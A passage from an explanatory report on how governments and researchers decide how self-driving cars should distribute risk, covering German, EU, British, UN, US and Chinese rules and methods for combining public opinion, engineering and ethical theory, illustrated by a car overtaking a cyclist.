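| Which rule could people accept after hearing the evidence and each other? | A citizens' forum that includes critics of the technology |

The order of the methods also matters. If researchers run the choice experiment before the interviews, it may measure precisely how people trade off delay against the risk of a collision but leave out the fear that keeps many of them from cycling at all.

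## What have governments decided?

Governments have ruled out a few ways of choosing whom a car may hit and left most of the choice to manufacturers. Germany and the European Union forbid a car to weigh lives by personal characteristics such as age, although many people would spare the young. Britain and the United Nations have focused on how well a car must drive and who is responsible for it. The US government lets companies judge whether their cars are safe enough, and intervenes mainly when something goes wrong.

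### Germany's ethics commission

Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) to write guidelines before the technology was ready. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The other 13 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and the head of the national consumer federation. They also included a senior manager from Daimler, another from Volkswagen and the president of ADAC, the German motoring club, but nobody from an organisation for cyclists or pedestrians.

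The commission agreed on 20 rules. One requires manufacturers to program the car to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. In another, the commission warns that nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is "ethically unquestionable".

Rule 9 goes furthest. It prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, as well as offsetting victims against one another. But it adds that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". Under the same rule, people who create the risks of traffic "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

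The commission forbids trading victims against each other but allows a car to reduce their number. It reconciles these rules by considering when the decision is made. In 2006 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state may not use innocent passengers as a means of saving others. The commission accepts this reasoning for people whose identity is known. But a programmer writes the software long before anyone knows who the victims will be, so a rule that lowers everybody's risk is in the interest even of those it later kills. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which protects everyone in advance but harms a few.

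This argument works only if the rule reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure", and few rules would. Suppose that a rule cuts pedestrians' yearly risk of death from 10 in a million to 4, and passengers' from 5 to 4. Everybody is safer, but pedestrians gain more. The commission could sensibly have asked only that everybody gain something. Even this weaker condition would exclude a car that always steers away from groups, since people who usually walk alone might be in more danger than before.

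The commission could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in danger and it can save only some of them. Saving as many as possible seemed reasonable, but the members asked for more research.

The commission also left its main example unresolved. A car on a hillside road comes upon children playing, and it can avoid them only by driving over a cliff with its occupant. The commission says nobody has a duty to sacrifice himself for others, which suggests the car should stay on the road. But if the children count as "non-involved", the car must not sacrifice them either.

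### What Germany made binding

Germany's parliament turned part of this into law in 2021. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, was meant to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular service, at first in fixed areas. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act now requires these vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

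| | Public preference in surveys and experiments | Commission, 2017 | Law, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or animals | People | People | People |
| Young or old | The young, if forced to choose | No distinction | No distinction |
| Fewer or more victims | Fewer | Fewer "may be justifiable" | No explicit rule |
| Hitting a bystander to save a group | Often acceptable | Forbidden | No explicit rule |

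The law goes against the preferences of the Moral Machine's visitors on age, but not necessarily those of the public, since most of Bigman and Gray's respondents also wanted equal treatment when that was an option. The commission's protection of bystanders conflicts more clearly with what people do. In virtual reality, most of the German participants hit a person on the pavement to save a group.

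Parliament left that protection out of section 1e and gave no instruction about minimising the number of casualties. Manufacturers therefore have to decide how far their cars should do so, though they are not entirely free to choose. The commission points out that a driver who kills one person to save several still acts unlawfully in Germany, even if a court might not find him culpable.

The law is stricter about ordinary traffic rules. If a car can continue only by breaking one, it must stop safely and propose a manoeuvre to a "technical supervisor", a person who may be far away, for approval. A German robotaxi would therefore need permission to cross a double line, which Waymo's cars in America do without human approval.

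The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must compensate victims even if no one proves fault, as keepers of ordinary cars in Germany must. The keeper's insurance must also cover the technical supervisor. Manufacturers can be liable for defects, but the commission did not want them to pay for every death. It compared crash-avoidance software to an airbag that inflates wrongly and kills someone. The death is still a wrong, but the maker is not liable if it did everything people could reasonably expect.

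The detailed procedure for approving the vehicles is in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), which parliament last amended in May 2026.

### The European Union turns to everyday risk

In 2019 the European Commission asked 14 independent experts for ethical advice. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, chaired the group, but it did not propose programming cars with that project's results. Its report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), treated dilemmas as an extreme case of distributing risk, which cars do all the time.

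They recommended measuring how much harm each group of road users suffers relative to its time on the road. If, hypothetically, cyclists accounted for 5% of that time but 15% of deaths, they would bear three times their share. Governments could then require cars to slow down near cyclists or leave them more room until the gap narrows, as long as total harm to other groups doesn't rise.

The group would also let cars be more careful around children, because children are less predictable. This does not conflict with the German ban on age distinctions if the planner estimates a higher probability that a child will run into the road, and slows the car down. Engineers should not give a child's life a higher weight in the planner's formula, because the car would still use that formula just before a crash, and would then favour the child over an old man. Extra care in ordinary driving gives children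 a good deal of protection without ranking anyone's life, so it may reduce the backlash that Awad and colleagues feared.

If a crash becomes unavoidable, the experts would accept whatever the car does by default, provided that it has shared out risk fairly until then and could not reasonably have prevented the situation. This rightly directs attention to the seconds before the crash became unavoidable, when the car could have slowed down. But almost any outcome can be described as a by-product of sensible risk management, so a regulator would need to know how the car weighs different people's risks before accepting that description.

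Another recommendation is that no group of road users should be in more danger from self-driving cars than from conventional driving. Bonnefon and colleagues apply this to every new model and software update, not to the average across a fleet, and they would not let cleaner air or less congestion compensate for extra injuries. The principle is good, but crash records alone could not show that an update satisfies it. Waymo's cars drive 4 million miles a week, so an update in use for six weeks would cover 24 million miles. Human drivers would be involved in about one fatal crash over twice that distance, so even a perfect record would prove very little about deaths. Regulators would have to rely mostly on simulations and track tests.

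These recommendations are only advice, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is binding. It sets the technical requirements that a fully automated vehicle must meet before a manufacturer can sell it in the EU. It repeats the German ban on weighing people by personal characteristics, and it also bans cars from prioritising their occupants' lives over those of people outside. A car that always protected its occupants, as three of the Basel experts wanted, would break this rule.

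The European regulation rules out a general preference for a car's occupants. Lawmakers thus sided with what respondents in the American surveys of 2015 judged to be right over what those respondents said they would buy. However, the regulation doesn't require a car to sacrifice its passenger, and it leaves open how a car should choose between one passenger and one pedestrian.

The regulation is still in force. The European Commission (2026) amended it in March, partly to revise the definition of automated valet parking.

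### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain has set a standard of driving instead of a list of priorities. According to CMS, the Automated Vehicles Act received royal assent on 20 May 2024. It requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

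The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had considered two alternatives, a car that never causes a crash through its own fault and a car that is safer than the average driver. When the previous government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher one.

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation document published on 17 June, argues that this standard is already higher than the average driver's. It proposes ten draft principles, mostly about how a car should behave. For instance, it should anticipate hazards, keep to traffic law and the Highway Code, behave predictably and respond properly to emergency services. It should also take particular care around people at higher risk, such as cyclists, children and disabled people.

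"Careful and competent" can mean different things. The Dutch vehicle authority, according to the consultation document, is considering comparing self-driving cars with drivers good enough to train as driving examiners. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) recommends explaining the British standard as that of "the very best drivers". A car would have to match the 90 safer drivers in the earlier example of 100 if the phrase just means sober and attentive, but do better than most of those 90 if it means the very best.

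The government decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. It argued that a few small trials could not produce enough data, that local crash records are unreliable, and that collision figures arrive too late to help decide whether to allow a car on the road. These are good reasons not to require a number before authorisation, but they are weaker once thousands of cars are in service, when a target for injuries would be easy enough to check.

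The public research consisted of six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, held separately for drivers and non-drivers. Participants distrusted information from manufacturers. They wanted the government to set the standard and independent bodies to check it, which the Act largely provides for. They also tended to assume that a careful and competent driver would have avoided any crash they were shown, and no regulator can promise that self-driving cars will avoid every crash.

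An earlier call for evidence drew 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. A companion document, also called *Automated vehicles* (2026), reports that 85% of the 59 respondents who answered the question wanted a principle on equality and fairness. No disability group responded, though the principle would matter a great deal to disabled people.

The British government's sixth draft principle, on fairness, is that cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This seems to allow an increase that is not disproportionate. If cyclists' risk rose by 5% while everyone else's halved, a manufacturer could argue that it had met the principle, whereas the EU's experts would object to any rise. The final version would protect cyclists better without the word "disproportionate".

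The draft does not specify whom a car should hit in a crash dilemma, only that the car should minimise "the potential for harm". The department also decided against a separate principle on explainability, which it thinks other parts of the framework can handle better. So far, then, engineers and road-safety specialists have had more influence on the principles than philosophers who ask whether a company can justify a car's decision to the people affected.

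British law is more specific about who is responsible. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* explains that every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. If nobody on board has to be ready to take over, a licensed operator has further duties. A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays an injured victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim therefore does not have to prove what went wrong in the software.

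The Act also provides for independent investigators, who look for the causes of incidents rather than someone to blame. The German commission had suggested a public body to learn from crashes in a similar way.

Most of this is not yet in operation. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted in June that the government had not listed any vehicle as automated under the 2018 Act. The consultation on the safety principles was due to close on 9 September, and the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full framework.

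### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. Until then, manufacturers had worried that a car built for one country would be shut out of others, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, including Britain, Japan and the members of the EU. The British government expects it to come into force in early 2027. A parallel technical regulation is for countries with their own systems, such as the United States and China. Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that these two countries led the work on it with Canada, Japan, Britain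 and the EU. A country that votes for the technical regulation must consider adopting it but can decide not to.

Both versions are built around a "safety case", which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. The manufacturer has to test the car in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and keep monitoring it after launch. Regulation 185 also uses the competent and careful human driver as its general standard.

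This puts the engineers' test of trustworthiness into legal form. It suits an international agreement, because governments that disagree about age or status can still agree on what counts as good evidence. But the independence of a safety case depends on who checks it, and the participants in the British workshops would want to know who that is, because they distrusted manufacturers' own information.

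### The United States and China

American manufacturers don't need government approval before they sell a car. They certify that it meets federal safety standards, which mainly cover equipment and crash protection and don't test how well software drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate afterwards and order a recall, but a company may issue one voluntarily first, as Waymo did with its school-bus recall while the agency was still investigating. Since 2021 the agency has also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but in 2025 it stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes.

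US states decide who may run self-driving cars on their roads. California requires permits, and a state law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send a company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic rule. Previously, police could stop a driverless car but had no driver to ticket. Texas had been more permissive, but in 2025 it passed a law requiring companies to get state authorisation before running driverless cars commercially.

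None of these rules specifies how a car should choose between victims. American companies therefore have more freedom than European ones to set their cars' priorities, and the American public has had little formal say in those priorities. The system has let Waymo build the driving record that European regulators now cite. It also means the public finds out about some faults only after the cars are in service.

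Some of China's clearest rules are local. Since 2022, Shenzhen has required the owner or manager of a fully driverless car to compensate victims if the car is at fault. The owner or manager can then recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. The British arrangement is similar, except that an insurer pays first.

### Fixed priorities or a standard of driving?

People can understand a rule about priorities, and lawmakers can debate it. Such a rule also treats people the same whichever company's car they meet. Regulators can test some of these rules even if nobody can read the car's neural network. For example, they can replace an adult with a child in a simulated crash and check that the car's choice doesn't change for that reason alone.

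But rules of this kind soon need exceptions. Hardly anyone disputes that cars should put people before property, yet even this rule worried the German commission. If a car avoids a pedestrian by hitting a fuel tanker, the spill could hurt many more people, and damage to a power line could black out a city. The commission kept the rule because it was simple enough to program and would prevent harm in most cases.

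A standard of driving covers every mile, including the close passes and hurried turns that affect people far more often than dilemmas do. Examiners already know how to judge much of it, and governments can raise it as the technology improves. But it gives little guidance in situations where good human drivers offer no example to follow. Courts forgive a driver who swerves the wrong way in a panic, but they decide afterwards, in light of the circumstances. As the German commission observed, that kind of judgment is hard to turn into instructions for a machine. A standard of driving also leaves open how a car should share out any spare room on the road.

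Holding a company liable for its cars encourages it to fix faults, but liability alone could also lead it to unfairly favour high earners. In many countries, compensation depends partly on the victim's lost earnings, so killing a well-paid lawyer can cost more than killing a cashier. A company that trained its cars purely to minimise expected payouts would have a financial reason to protect the lawyer. People rejected this preference for high status when researchers let them ask for equal treatment. A ban on weighing personal characteristics prevents cars from acting on it, so even countries that rely on a driving standard and company liability should have one.

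## How can public, engineering and philosophical views be combined?

A sensible way to combine the three groups' views is to give each a different job. Members of the public know which risks and delays they would accept, engineers can estimate how large those risks are, and philosophers can test whether the reasons for a rule would satisfy the people it endangers. Scholars have proposed several such procedures, but all of them still require someone to choose the weights, and none is known to have been used on a commercial self-driving car.

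### How much authority should public opinion have?

The bioethicist John Harris has called the Moral Machine study "useless" and thinks it "outrageous in the extreme" to let individual preferences decide whom a car spares. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, reject both this view and the opposite one, that cars should simply do what most people want.

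One reason to listen to the public is that self-driving cars endanger people whether or not they ride in them. Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, point out that this danger affects the rights to life and bodily integrity, which a democracy has to protect by law, and people who will live under a law should have a part in making it. Another reason is practical. Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024), in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, warn that people may refuse to use machines whose goals conflict with their moral views, and the benefits would then be lost.

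The strongest argument against relying on public opinion is that it can be deeply prejudiced. Large majorities once accepted the subordination of women, so the popularity of a view does not make it right. People's answers also shift with their mood and the wording of the question. Even the strongest preferences are hard to identify. Awad and colleagues suggested sparing the young as one of three building blocks for machine ethics, but in the Eastern cluster the preference for sparing law-abiding people was stronger than this one.

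Savulescu and colleagues reply that ignoring the public would not get rid of unreliable intuitions. Moral theories conflict, and philosophers rely partly on their own intuitions to choose between them. Those intuitions also change with how a question is worded, and philosophers are an unusual group. A government could also choose ethicists who already agreed with it.

Supporters and critics of using public opinion to set the rules are both partly right, because it includes people's views about risks to themselves and their views about other people's lives. A cyclist who would rather have a car wait behind her than pass at half a metre has a strong claim to be heard, because the risk is hers. Someone who thinks the old should die before the young is judging other people's lives, and being in the majority gives him no similar claim. Elected representatives can also legitimately pass a law that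 most people dislike. The public is therefore entitled to a say in how the rules are made, but not to have its survey answers programmed into cars.

### Filtering preferences through ethical theory

John Rawls described a method of moral reasoning now called reflective equilibrium. A person compares her judgments about particular cases with her general principles, and revises whichever she finds less convincing until they fit together. For example, she may believe that a car should always minimise deaths, but be appalled at the idea of it ramming a skidding motorcyclist to save a crowd. She then has to give up either the principle or her judgment about the case.

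Savulescu and colleagues adapt this method to a whole society. Researchers first collect the public's preferences and screen them. They discard answers that depend on the order or wording of the questions, make sure that participants understood the case and had time to think, and check that the sample represents the population. Where possible, they also compare what people say with what they do. For example, fewer than 45% of pregnant women say in surveys that they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so.

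Policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, technical experts and members of the public then compare the surviving preferences with the main ethical theories. A preference that is widespread and fits several theories is a strong candidate for policy. One that conflicts with most reasonable theories should have no influence, however popular it is. Unlike Rawls's method, this one does not revise the theories, because it aims to find a defensible policy rather than settle which theory is true.

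Savulescu and colleagues apply the procedure to the Moral Machine data, using utilitarianism, contractualism and a Kantian view on which people's equal dignity rules out trading one life for another. They discard the public's preference for saving women over men because it conflicts with all three theories. Utilitarianism and contractualism support the public's preference for saving the larger number, so they keep it. In a separate study about scarce medical resources, 107 of 109 people chose to save five lives rather than toss a coin between the five and one other. The results are less clear for age, where Savulescu and colleagues suggest that a car might favour a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old but perhaps not over a 20-year-old.

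The example also shows a weakness in the screening, which missed the most serious problem with the data. Savulescu and colleagues judged the preferences robust partly because written and pictorial versions of the dilemmas gave the same results. But Bigman and Gray had already shown that the results on age change completely if people can choose equal treatment. Researchers therefore need to vary the available answers as well as how they present the dilemmas.

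The second weakness is that the theories are not independent. The contractualist in this example chooses a rule without knowing who she will be in the crash, so she wants the car to save more people because this improves her own chances. That is close to Harsanyi's argument for maximising average well-being, and Savulescu and colleagues themselves cite evidence that people who choose this way often reach utilitarian answers. Counting the two theories separately therefore counts much the same argument twice. A contractualist who compared people's complaints one at a time would find all six equally strong, which gives much less support to saving the five.

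Whoever chooses the theories or the people who apply them can therefore influence the result. Savulescu and colleagues want a broad panel that includes marginalised groups, but leave its selection to others. They also admit that they have no set method for cases where only some theories support a popular preference. They suggest giving more weight to theories that match the public's views, which would count public opinion twice.

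### Using only reasons that people can share

Brändle and Schmidt worry about people who reject the moral theory chosen for self-driving cars. They imagine a Kantian in a country where every car follows utilitarian rules. If she cannot use the cars in good conscience, she may eventually be unable to get around, and nobody could justify this to her by citing a theory she has good reason to reject.

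Their solution is public reason, another idea from Rawls. It requires the government to justify important laws with reasons that citizens of different religions and philosophies can all accept. Researchers begin by finding out which relevant moral beliefs people share, such as a right to mobility and a belief that nobody may impose serious health risks on others. These two beliefs conflict on the road, so researchers then work out different ways to adjust them into a consistent system, and any belief may be revised. Citizens should then adopt the most plausible system, and reopen the question if new arguments or experiences give them reason to.

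People can support the same rule for different reasons. For example, a car might be able to reduce the danger to a cyclist at a slightly higher risk of hitting an object. One person might support this because a crash would hurt the cyclist more than the passenger, and another because the passenger's heavy, fast car created the danger. A rule that both can accept is likely to last longer than a bargain between parties, which the losers will try to undo as soon as they have enough votes.

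Shared beliefs, however, tend to be vague. Nearly everyone thinks cars should be careful near cyclists, but this does not determine how close a car may pass. Brändle and Schmidt accept that people may share a belief and still give it different weights. Somebody, probably the researchers, also has to judge which system is "most plausible" and which citizens count as "reasonable". They could leave out an awkward minority by calling it unreasonable.

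If people agree on too little, Brändle and Schmidt suggest holding self-driving cars to roughly the same rules as human drivers and settling the rest by majority vote. They consider this a wasted opportunity, because a computer could follow better rules than a person can. Such rules are also hard to program, since drivers need abilities such as anticipating what others will do to follow traffic law. They also consider a ban, for instance if citizens cannot agree on whether the cars are morally permissible.

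Banning self-driving cars would need as much justification as allowing them, because keeping safer cars off the road also imposes a serious risk on people who never agreed to it. A government cannot treat human driving as the neutral option just because it came first.

### Pooling the judgments of different groups

Cecchini and colleagues propose a hybrid method that starts from moral intuitions, which they define as moral judgments made quickly and with confidence. They choose intuitions over ordinary preferences because they think that people who judge morally look for ways to cooperate instead of seeking their own advantage. Researchers would collect and compare the intuitions of groups such as students, workers, philosophers and AI experts. These groups should also include professional drivers, because the American truck drivers felt strongly that nobody had asked them.

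Prejudices can also be quick and confident, so the method depends on reducing bias. Researchers might tell participants that a question is controversial, which makes people less overconfident, or show them how else a risky manoeuvre could have ended, which reduces hindsight bias. The researchers then ask what reasons support each intuition and discuss those reasons with other scholars. Some disagreements will remain even though both sides are unbiased and have good reasons. Cecchini and colleagues call this "reasonable intuition conflict" and leave it to politics.

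Stopping there is honest, but the researchers have considerable power before that point because they choose the participants and decide which intuitions are biased. Deciding which intuitions are biased is partly a moral judgement. Cecchini and colleagues accept that their method depends on some values from the start, such as respect for human dignity.

The evidence for this method is also less settled than its supporters have suggested. Dubljević said in a press release about the group's 2025 study of philosophers (AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions*) that the technique had "tremendous potential for AI training" because philosophers of every school had reached the same conclusions. But in the group's 2026 study, ethicists' views on rule-keeping reversed between text and video, and cars should not be trained on judgments that depend on the format.

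### May the car cross a solid line?

Suryana and colleagues asked experts about a self-driving car deciding whether to overtake a cyclist. The car can wait behind, squeeze past, or break the law by crossing the solid double lines to give the cyclist more room.

Under the procedure of Savulescu and colleagues, researchers would first survey the public, including cyclists and drivers who meet self-driving cars coming the other way. They would have to discard judgments people made after learning how the manoeuvre ended, since the Cardiff experiments showed how much a collision affects blame.

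The panel would then turn to the theories. A utilitarian would let the car cross the line if the benefits outweighed the risk of a head-on crash and any loss of respect for road markings. A contractualist would ask who could reasonably object. The cyclist could object to a close pass, and an oncoming driver to meeting a car on the wrong side of the road, but neither has much of a complaint if the car crosses when the road is visibly clear. Some deontologists might say that a traffic law binds even when breaking it is harmless, and others that this law exists to protect people and allows exceptions that also protect them.

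All three theories therefore count against squeezing past, and under two of them the car may cross when the road is clear. The panel's choice between crossing and waiting depends on how much weight it gives to obeying the law. Parliament could remove the conflict by writing an exception into the law. One of the experts said British drivers may already cross such lines to pass a cyclist travelling below 10 mph.

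The hybrid method would make more use of what each group knows. Cyclists can describe how it feels to have a car close behind or beside them. Engineers can calculate how much empty road the car needs to pass. Suppose the car travels at 50 km/h and the cyclist at 25, and passing means gaining 25 metres on the cyclist. This takes 3.6 seconds, during which the car covers 50 metres and an oncoming car at the same speed covers another 50. The car must therefore detect at least 100 metres of clear road before it starts to pass. Engineers cannot calculate whether it should require 120 metres or 200, because that depends on how much risk is acceptable.

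Asking people for their reasons also helps, because they can use the same word for different concerns. Several of the experts thought the car should overtake, and only one, a specialist in law, said it should stay behind. Experts cited safety on both sides, but some meant the danger of overtaking and others the risks of holding up traffic. Researchers can measure these risks separately. The experts' views are only a rough guide, though, because the interviewers asked what the car would do, and only some experts added what it should do.

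If people still disagreed about breaking the law, Cecchini and colleagues would pass the question to politicians, who would have to choose a weight. Compromise can produce a very bad result here. To illustrate this, the table gives each option invented marks out of ten.

| | Obeying the line | Passenger's time | Cyclist's safety and comfort | Total, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind | 10 | 2 | 5 | 17 |
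| Pass close, just over the line | 7 | 9 | 4 | 20 |
| Pass wide, well over the line | 4 | 9 | 9 | 22 |

With equal weights, the car passes wide. If obeying the line counts more than twice as much as each of the other two, the car waits. Suppose half of a committee wants the car to pass wide, half wants it to wait, and they compromise on a weight of 1.8 for obeying the line. Passing close then scores highest, with 25.6 against 25.2 for passing wide and 25 for waiting. The car therefore passes close, which is the worst option for the cyclist and one that nobody on the committee wanted. A minimum passing distance, applied before the scoring, would prevent this. Committees should therefore check what a car would do under a set of weights before agreeing to it.

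The danger appeared when Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) simulated a similar choice in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, with a cyclist riding at 5 km/h and no oncoming traffic. They scored four paths from the viewpoints of a policymaker who wants the car to stay in its lane, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants room and dislikes being followed. When the three viewpoints had equal weight, passing with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Small changes in the weights sometimes changed which path scored highest. The researchers do not recommend any particular weights.

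Their formulas contain further choices that look purely technical. With the constants they use, a car that is a metre over the line loses about 18% of the policymaker's marks at that moment, and a car that is a metre too close to the cyclist loses about 18% of the cyclist's marks for safe distance. Many people would think the second much worse. The researchers also add a "balance" factor to discourage weights that neglect anyone, but it multiplies every path's score by the same number, so it cannot change which path scores highest once the weights are set. A cyclist with a tiny weight would still have almost no influence on the car.

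### Turning the result into engineering

Value-sensitive design is a method for turning values, such as respect for cyclists, into technical requirements that a programmer can work from. Cecchini and colleagues describe a four-stage version by Umbrello and van de Poel, which begins by studying what the people affected value and need. Experts then combine these values and translate them into requirements. The stages repeat, so developers can revise the requirements when they see how people respond to the finished system.

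In the overtaking case, the value might be that cyclists should feel safe. This could lead to a rule that cars must not crowd them, and then to a requirement to leave at least 1.5 metres when passing, which engineers can test. The requirement doesn't fully capture the value, because 1.5 metres feels very different at 30 km/h and at 80 km/h. Cyclists would have to try the result and say whether they felt safe.

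This method can also make trade-offs less common. Engineers who start from a formula will look for the right weight to give to crossing the line, while those who start from people's needs might notice that the car could take a road with a cycle lane. But when no design can avoid a conflict between values, somebody still has to decide which value matters more. Cecchini and colleagues add that the method doesn't explain in detail how to keep bias out of the values it starts with.

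Engineers also have to know that such methods exist. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (Hladikova, Wang and Martinho, 2025) presents a free online guide for practitioners, developed from an earlier collection of 106 tools and methods. The guide follows the stages of software development, from design to monitoring, and has a section on self-driving cars. Most of the tools it lists address general problems with AI, such as protecting privacy or explaining a model's output.

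In January 2024, Hladikova and colleagues sent a survey about the guide to 40 self-driving car companies, and only nine people replied. All nine found the guide relatable, but three said they would adopt it and three said they would not. Respondents asked for case studies, step-by-step instructions and guidance on which steps were essential. Hladikova and colleagues say the study "validated" their approach, but nine replies are too few to support that claim, and the respondents were probably more interested in ethics than most of their colleagues.

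The most useful finding may be that ethics comes up more often late in a project than early. Five of the nine said it came up most of the time or always during testing, but only one said the same of the earliest stage. By the time a car is in testing, its designers have already made many of the choices that determine how it behaves around a cyclist, and changing them is expensive.

### From proposals to real cars

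Savulescu and colleagues applied their procedure only to survey data, and Brändle and Schmidt's proposal is purely theoretical. The hybrid method is a research plan, and the scoring system for overtaking has run only in a simple simulation. Value-sensitive design has come closer to engineering. Suryana and colleagues cite a 2018 project that applied it to the logic of a self-driving system. No robotaxi service is known to use any of the four proposals or the scoring system.

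The closest thing to a real trial of these proposals is the work of official bodies such as Germany's ethics commission, which included carmakers but no cyclists' organisations. Companies are also settling such questions themselves, as Waymo has done by letting its cars cross double lines. A regulator could ask Waymo how long its cars wait before crossing, how much clear road they require and how close they pass to cyclists. A panel that included cyclists could then discuss those numbers, which would test the proposals better than another hypothetical crash scenario.
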